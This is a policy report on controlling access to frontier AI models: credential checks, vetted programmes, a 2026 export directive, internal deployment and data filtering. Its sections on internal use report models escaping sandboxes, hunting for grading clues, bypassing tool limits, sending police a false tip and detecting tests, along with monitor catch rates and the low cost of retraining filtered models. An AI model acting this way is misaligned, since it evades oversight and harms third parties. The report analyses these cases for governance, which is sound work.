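The proposal addresses questions whose danger depends on who is asking. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants to design a virus that escapes immunity. The model cannot use the conversation to distinguish between them, because either could claim to be a vaccine researcher.

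Wybitul's system would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and level of risk.
2. The developer decides which credential each category requires.
3. As the model answers, a classifier checks whether the answer falls into a restricted category.
4. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials, then gives the answer, refuses it or asks the user to get verified. In borderline cases it might answer but keep a more detailed log.

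In the biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul puts the one-time cost of an ID check at under $2 per user.

The system would also make it harder to split a forbidden question into several innocent-looking ones, because it would refuse the sensitive parts by default. An attacker would need a real credential instead of clever wording. But a credential check on one company's model offers no protection if another company's model, or an open-weight one, answers the same questions for anyone.

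Wybitul distinguishes two ways of using credentials. If a developer asks for them only where the model would otherwise refuse, honest users lose nothing and some gain access. Safety then depends entirely on the checks being strict enough, since each credential unlocks something that used to be closed. If the developer also asks for credentials where the model now answers freely, it inconveniences honest users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries to Anthropic's models. Most people would therefore rarely encounter the rule, but virologists would run into it constantly.

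Nobody has tested the system as a whole. The classifier is the hardest part, because one fast enough to check every answer may be less capable than the model it checks, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of restricted knowledge in its own module inside the model, so that a user who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge. This idea is still entirely theoretical.

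Developers can use a simpler process to decide who gets access to specialised biology tools, such as software that designs proteins. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose access tiers based on how risky the tool itself is, according to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). If a tool does only one thing, the developer can assess its risk once and check users accordingly, without a classifier to work out what they are asking about.

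### Honest users shut out, harmful users let in

Any check admits some harmful applicants and rejects some honest ones, and making it stricter usually reduces the first error but increases the second. Suppose that 10,000 people apply and ten of them intend harm. A check that stops eight of the ten and wrongly rejects 5% of the others admits two harmful applicants and turns away about 500 honest ones. A stricter check that stops nine but rejects 20% of the others keeps out one more harmful applicant and about 1,500 more honest ones. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published its real error rates.

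The first kind of error has affected biologists most. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When people asked about their lab results or symptoms, their questions often went to a weaker model. In August, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that cut these interventions by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so the company said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

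Anthropic argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a good reason to launch with a crude filter, since programmers and other users lost little by it. But the filter also made biologists wait longest for a model that the company expected to do the most good in biology and medicine. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

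Vetted access, which is meant to solve this problem, favours large, well-documented institutions. Anthropic's Defense tier is the highest an independent researcher can reach. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. In September Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and OpenAI's academic plan covers only US universities. A public health laboratory in a poorer country may have as good a reason as an American drug company to use a biology model, but find it harder to prove its credentials.

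OpenAI has partly corrected this. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that funds access for developers of pandemic defences and accepts applications from anywhere in the world. The company has also given access to CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases.

Harmful users who get in are much harder to count, because a successful impostor looks like any other customer. The companies check the organisation and the person applying on its behalf, but mostly let the organisation choose the individual users. Anthropic asks applicants for the Red Team and Specialized tiers to attest that they carry out background checks. By contrast, the FBI checks every scientist in laboratories that hold select agents.

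Anthropic's limits on the number of users therefore matter. If each user had a 0.1% chance per year (again an invented figure) of misusing the model or losing an account to a thief, an organisation with 75 users would have about a 7% chance of at least one such incident in a year, and one with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance. Anthropic also makes organisations replace their access keys at least every seven days or stop using keys altogether, so a stolen key soon stops working.

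The harm an impostor could do depends on what the restricted model adds. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is not much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. It scored 63.4% on a broad test of life-science research, against 58.8% for GPT-5.5, and 53.3% against 44.1% on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It did slightly worse on a test of virology troubleshooting, scoring 51.2% against 53.7%. An impostor would therefore gain mainly from the absence of refusals and real-time blocking. OpenAI could reduce that risk without making the model less capable by turning on real-time blocking for the few subjects closest to weapons.

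Vetting for good intentions also does little to prevent accidents. GovAI argues that policymakers have focused on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to biosafety. A well-meaning laboratory can pass an identity check and still handle a virus carelessly. Wybitul's biosafety certificate would help because it is evidence of training as well as identity. OpenAI considers biosafety controls before admitting institutions to its special access programme, but an institution's controls don't show that each user knows how to work safely.

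### The export directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government overrode Anthropic's decisions about access. An executive order of June 2 had set up federal screening of new models, but Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, and the government intervened only after the release.

On Friday, June 12, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, according to VPN Central's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*.

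The government was worried that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the reported weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Before the launch, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and had not found one. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

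Nationality was a poor criterion for limiting this danger. A technique that gets past the safeguards works just as well for an American criminal, and a foreign intelligence service can open an account in an American's name. The pathogen law of 2001 was much narrower than a ban on all foreigners. It barred most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism.

The government never published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers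 in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It was also a sharp change for an administration that had said in 2025 it would rescind its predecessor's export rule for AI.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that in late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable 5 worldwide.

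In the meantime Anthropic had agreed to several things:

- It would let federal authorities test its frontier models for weaknesses before release.
- It would assign research teams to the government's security concerns.
- It would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them.

Bove writes that this effectively made the same models available to the same groups as before the directive. The lasting change was that the government would see future models earlier. Anthropic presented these steps as its own commitments, but it was not negotiating freely, because the government had just shut down its main products. Bove also cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

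The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn almost immediately, which it could not have done with GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded the weights. But every legitimate user also lost access. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If such directives became common, developers might have to ask every user for a passport, which would make public access a form of vetted access.

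### Who controls the gatekeepers

A common objection to vetting is that it gives a few companies and agencies too much power. OpenAI and Anthropic write the criteria, judge the applications, monitor the users and decide whom to remove. An applicant that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application. Both companies sell AI products and may have to judge applications from competitors. Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that tight restrictions could concentrate control of the technology, and the 2026 programmes lend some support to that warning.

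Government involvement can make this worse or better. Officials have no commercial reason to favour one applicant over another, but they may have a political one. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so some observers suspected that the June directive singled the company out. Nobody has shown that it did, but outsiders could not rule it out because the government kept the directive and its reasons secret.

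Defenders of vetting reply that wrongly denying someone access is easier to correct than wrongly publishing a model's weights. A company can give access next month to a scientist it wrongly rejected, and Anthropic could restore Fable 5 after 18 days, but nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it does not justify leaving every decision to the company that built the model.

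If a few companies and agencies were the only users of a much more capable model for several years, they might also gain a commercial or military lead that releasing the model later would not remove. Open-weight models have so far caught up in hacking within months, so control over any one capability has been brief. But developers can restrict each new generation, which would always keep the same institutions ahead.

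The rules for select agents, such as anthrax, divide power over access between Congress, the laboratories, the FBI and the government programme that approves or refuses applicants. No single organisation controls the whole process, and none of them profits from selling the agents. Such a system is slower to change, as the tier of most tightly controlled pathogens shows, and a law that named particular AI capabilities could be out of date within a year.

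Without a new law, AI companies could still share some of their power to decide who gets access. They could publish how many applicants they reject and why, and let an outside panel hear appeals. The panel would not need access to the model's weights, since most disputes would be about the applicant's identity, purpose and security. The panel would be less useful for the most dangerous capabilities, because the company may be unable to explain a refusal without revealing what the model can do.

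## Controls on what developers do with unreleased models

Restricting a model's public release does not limit its use inside the company that developed it. Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse access to an outside biologist or security firm, but neither company needs outside permission to let its own staff use the same model. Staff can run it with fewer safeguards than customers get, and it may help build its successor.

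Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warns in its summary of *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that internal models may have permission to change code, run commands and reach critical systems. It adds that a company may discover what a model can do by using it, before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

Developers normally keep frontier models in-house for a period before release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* notes that this period lasts months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's most capable model on July 15, 2026 was "Model 2", which was available only to its own staff and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

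Restricting public access therefore prolongs internal deployment that would happen anyway. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use some models only internally and never release them, because a company that automates its own research can get further ahead by keeping its best model to itself. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company is withholding a model for this reason or out of caution.

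### How withholding a model changes each risk

Internal deployment carries several risks, and withholding the model from the public affects them differently:

| Risk | Effect of withholding the model |
|---|---|
| Misuse by staff | Mostly none, though a model that nobody else has is more useful to a dishonest employee |
| Theft of the weights | A stronger motive for thieves, but fewer copies to protect |
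| Unintended actions by the model | Little effect on testing, but a rise if staff use the model more or for longer |
| A gap between what insiders and the public know | A direct increase |

Employees can misuse a model whether or not the public has it, so restricting public access leaves most insider risk unchanged. The Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, for example, already worked with anthrax. But restricting a new hacking model adds some risk, because if outsiders can't use it to check their software, a dishonest employee can use it to find flaws that nobody has repaired. Giving defenders early access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, reduces this added risk.

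Withholding a model from the public could make theft more or less likely. A foreign intelligence service has more reason to steal a model if it cannot buy access. A public release does not remove the motive, since a thief would also get a copy without safeguards. Release also usually means running the model on more servers, which gives attackers more places to steal it from. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure had been growing faster than its defences.

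From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and it set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These controls would have been just as necessary if Anthropic had planned to offer the model to everyone the following month, because someone could still have stolen the weights before the release.

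### Models that act on real systems

Unintended actions have produced the most evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models included Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

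The models had been told that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think the targets were simulated. This only partly explains their behaviour, because when Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. In the original incidents, the models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to conceal what they had done.

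The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was a more serious failure of containment. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) recount in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models looked online for answers to a set of hacking challenges, then for clues to how OpenAI was grading them. Nobody was monitoring the models, and they had enough time and computing power to keep trying until they escaped the sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain them.

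On October 9 Anthropic reported a further group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had done four kinds of things it should not have done:

- It used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

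Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the July incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5, a small model, to the public the year before, so withholding stronger models played no part in the incident. Most of the other tests would also have taken place under any release policy.

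Release rules can add to the risk inside a company, because a developer that must prove a model safe before releasing it will probably run more tests, including tests with the safeguards off. Nobody has measured how much risk these extra tests add, or how much comes from staff using a withheld model for longer.

### Controls inside the companies

Developers can address risks before a model is finished. Anthropic traces some of its models' bad behaviour to flawed training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree.

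In April Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in use. A rule about public release could not have fixed this, because the flaws affected the model while the company was still building it.

Companies can also review a model before staff use it widely. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, point out that Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in monitored internal use. Early versions escaped a restricted environment and, when asked to stop one test, shut down others as well. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered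 that it might be in a test, which makes good results on those tests weaker evidence of how it would behave in actual use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili want developers to widen internal access in stages, monitor the model continuously and renew its authorisation periodically.

Anthropic already monitors its internal agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the company's figures. One system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, but passes only the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers.

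A low rate of blocked actions could mean the agents behave well or the system misses a lot of misbehavior. Coverage is also incomplete. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks, covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the findings, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without the company's permission. They probably could not have made one that was hard to shut down. The companies' monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. This is useful protection, but a persistent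 agent could still succeed. The study did not cover subtler ways agents might undermine human control.

### Models that help build their successors

The gap between insiders and the public may grow fastest if unreleased models speed up AI research. Apollo is most concerned about a loop in which an internal model helps develop a better one, which then takes over more of the research. A model with hidden goals could use that position to alter its successors' training or make copies of itself. Even if the models were obedient, a few people in the company could gain great economic or political power before outsiders noticed.

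In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated the work was. A model may misjudge its own contribution, and the share of tasks it leads doesn't show how important those tasks are. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up progress much if the hardest decisions or a shortage of computing power still held the company back.

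Google DeepMind's experience seems to fit that possibility. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the lab's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. The two companies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. But Google DeepMind's position is not entirely consistent, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

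Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that progress would double only if AI increased productivity by about ten times as much as the company had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that a 40-fold speed-up in labour would far more than double progress, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough to double it. The disagreement matters for access restrictions because a faster developer gains a larger advantage from each month that it keeps a model to itself.

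METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The review was published in November, almost four months after the date it covered, which was long enough for Anthropic to have put newer models into use.

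### What outside reviewers could establish

METR had reached a similar verdict about misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

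If risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it could rise with the next model even if the company keeps all its controls in place. Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it removed nothing. The terms have since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

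Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to speak of "auditing" companies' safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An inspector with better access can at least confirm simpler facts, such as who has access to the weights, whether monitoring is switched on and how many agents run without it.

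### What the law requires for internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses companies' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework covering, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. By default, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months.

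SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One instead covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the escape from the sandbox met that definition. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and they may be the most likely to know about a hidden problem.

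New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's approach. It shortens the deadline for reporting safety incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model or lets staff use it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to protect unreleased weights against insiders as well as hackers. But they must give the EU's AI Office a full safety report on a model only when they put it on the European market. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

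Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU and found that "deploy" could often be read to include internal use. Regulators could argue for that reading, but a company could dispute it in court. California's SB 53 is harder to dispute on this point because it mentions internal use explicitly.

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before anyone has decided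 what the auditors should check.

Several groups want binding rules. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier make the same argument, citing the summer's incidents, which happened before any customer had the models. They add that competition discourages any single company from slowing down, since it could permanently lose its position to a rival that does not. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate, arguing that voluntary reports have proved insufficient.

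The incidents support their argument about timing. They are weaker evidence for any particular law, because several resulted from ordinary mistakes in setting up tests, which companies already have a strong interest in correcting. Compulsory reporting would still help other developers avoid the same mistakes, including ones that a company might be too embarrassed to disclose voluntarily.

### Compared with a registered laboratory

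Laboratories that hold select agents face controls that AI developers mostly do not:

| Control | Laboratory with select agents | US developer with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Must register before it can hold an agent | None, though California requires a published safety framework |
| Inspection | Government inspectors visit | Outside reviewers come by invitation, and six companies have promised to hire auditors |
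| Staff checks | The FBI checks everyone with access | The company decides, though the EU code asks for background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights |
| Incident reports | Every release, even if nobody falls ill | Serious incidents only, under state law |

The absence of a licence matters most when something goes wrong. The CDC could suspend Texas A&M University's registration after the university's violations, but US AI developers have no equivalent registration that a regulator could suspend. The export directive of June 2026 barred Anthropic's non-citizen employees from two models, but it was an improvised measure aimed at foreigners' access and set no standards for internal use.

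Inspection is developing faster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes full-time auditors inside AI companies as one way to verify an international halt to some AI research. The proposal is based on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. METR's six staff at Anthropic have access similar to that of resident inspectors, but they are there because the company agreed to it, and no law requires its competitors to do the same.

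AI companies could easily adopt the background checks that laboratories use to identify employees with criminal records. These would address only part of the problem, because they would not cover software agents, which took unauthorised actions in 2026. The closest equivalent for an agent is to test it before giving it access to sensitive systems and monitor it while it works. Stix and colleagues recommend both, along with tiers of staff access and a board inside the company to oversee internal deployment. Such a board would have the same conflict of interest as a university committee that judges research its own institution wants to conduct.

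The difference in reporting thresholds is understandable. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, while MacCarthy and Beier cite a news report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. A state office could not examine that many individually. But a high threshold hides minor failures that might be early signs of a more serious one. It can also leave the people affected uninformed. Philadelphia police called the two months it took to detect and report Claude's false tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Requiring a short standard form for minor incidents and fuller reports for serious ones would avoid most of the burden.

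### A few insiders or millions of users

Defenders of restriction can reply that a few thousand closely monitored employees are much safer than millions of anonymous users, and for deliberate misuse they are probably right. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 employees and a million members of the public could use the same model. If each person were equally likely to cause a disaster with it, public access would carry 500 times the risk. Even with a stronger model and no safeguards, ordinary staff are unlikely to be 500 times as dangerous per person as the public.

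The comparison is less favourable for unintended actions, because counting employees leaves out the AI agents, which make up most of the actors inside the company. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion monitored decisions in one month, and some had access to code and computing systems that no customer can reach. The company's *Risk Report* claims that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely to come from external use than from internal use. On that view, restricting public access does little to reduce the risk.

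Outsiders also find out more slowly when internal controls fail. Millions of users will soon discover and publicise many of a public model's faults, but an internal model's faults may be known only to staff whose employer decides what to disclose. Jurkovic and colleagues changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the public could not see. Releasing a model would expose its faults sooner but would also make it available to people who want to misuse it. Compulsory reports and inspectors with a legal right of entry could provide much of the same information without releasing the model.

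## Controls on training data, DNA orders and laboratory work

Rules about who may use a model stop working once anyone can download an equivalent. Other controls don't depend on who has the model. A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous skill. Governments can also control the physical steps between a model's answer and a pathogen, such as buying DNA and working in a laboratory.

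### Filtering the training data of protein models

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights. Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* found safeguards of any kind on fewer than 3% of the biology models in its dataset, though the most capable ones tended to have more.

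AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, was summarising an October study by its own staff and outside researchers. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked with ESM-2, a widely used model design. Such a model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns by guessing hidden letters. Scientists can then use it to predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

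The researchers trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on either the full data or a filtered version. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of entries), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of entries).

Filtering mainly weakened predictions about viral proteins. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in these proteins. Models trained without viral proteins made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the corresponding improvement on other proteins. In the largest model, filtering clearly worsened predictions only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and had almost no effect on predictions for the family that includes influenza.

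The protection was also cheap to undo. Training the filtered models further on the excluded proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79.

The computing needed to restore a model rose by a factor of 32 to 83 as model size increased from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 100 billion parameters would cost very roughly $3,000 to $14,000, which an organised group could easily afford.

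Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and tested a single design. They did not account for the resources needed to collect the removed sequences, though most are public. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to help someone build a weapon.

Results for language models are similar. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without text on dual-use biology resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text. A few hundred steps can undo refusal training, so filtering the training data is a much stronger safeguard. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a training run long enough to defeat filtering would cost about $50, if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

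An attacker also needs some skill in machine learning, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can now help people remove the safeguards from biology models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers without blocking them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese developer, tried a similar approach for hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed its model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The skill came from security material in its general training data and security exercises among its practice tasks. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

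Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

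| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had already learned about hacking.

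The cuts made even less difference to attackers than the scores suggest, because attackers could use DeepSeek's model instead. Filtering by one developer protects the public only if the other developers do the same.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as people checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Both arguments are reasonable, but a model that can exploit four in five of these flaws is still dangerous. Refusals may not add much protection either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the earlier Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing when British and American government testers examined it.

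### Restricting new pathogen data

If anyone can restore a filtered model by training it on the missing data, governments could try to control the data. In February 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposed doing this for newly created data about viruses, using five "Biosecurity Data Levels":

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern (the vast majority of biological data) |
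| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How animal viruses change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| 3 | What makes human viruses transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms |

Level 0 data would stay open. For the most hazardous data, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". An approved scientist would send code to a secure system rather than download the data, and the system would run the code and release only results that had passed a check. If the scientist trained a model there on highly hazardous data, the weights would have to stay in the system. Health researchers in England already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs. The restrictions would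 lapse for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing matters more.

The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to the skill in question, especially laboratory measurements of what particular mutations do. AISI's study partly supports this. Removing some virus families hurt performance mainly on those families, so the models could not easily make up for the missing data with data from other viruses. But after training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, the largest filtered model recovered 33% of its lost performance on one set of viral tests and 63% on another. Some other models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will spread.

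Data controls also cannot withdraw what scientists have already published, including the viral sequences that restored AISI's models. They would therefore do little against today's models, but could matter more if future models depend on new measurements.

### How suppliers screen a DNA order

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence needs the DNA, as the Canadian team that reconstructed horsepox did. A supplier that screens its orders works roughly as follows:

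1. It verifies who the customer is.
2. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a member of staff examines the order.
4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it.

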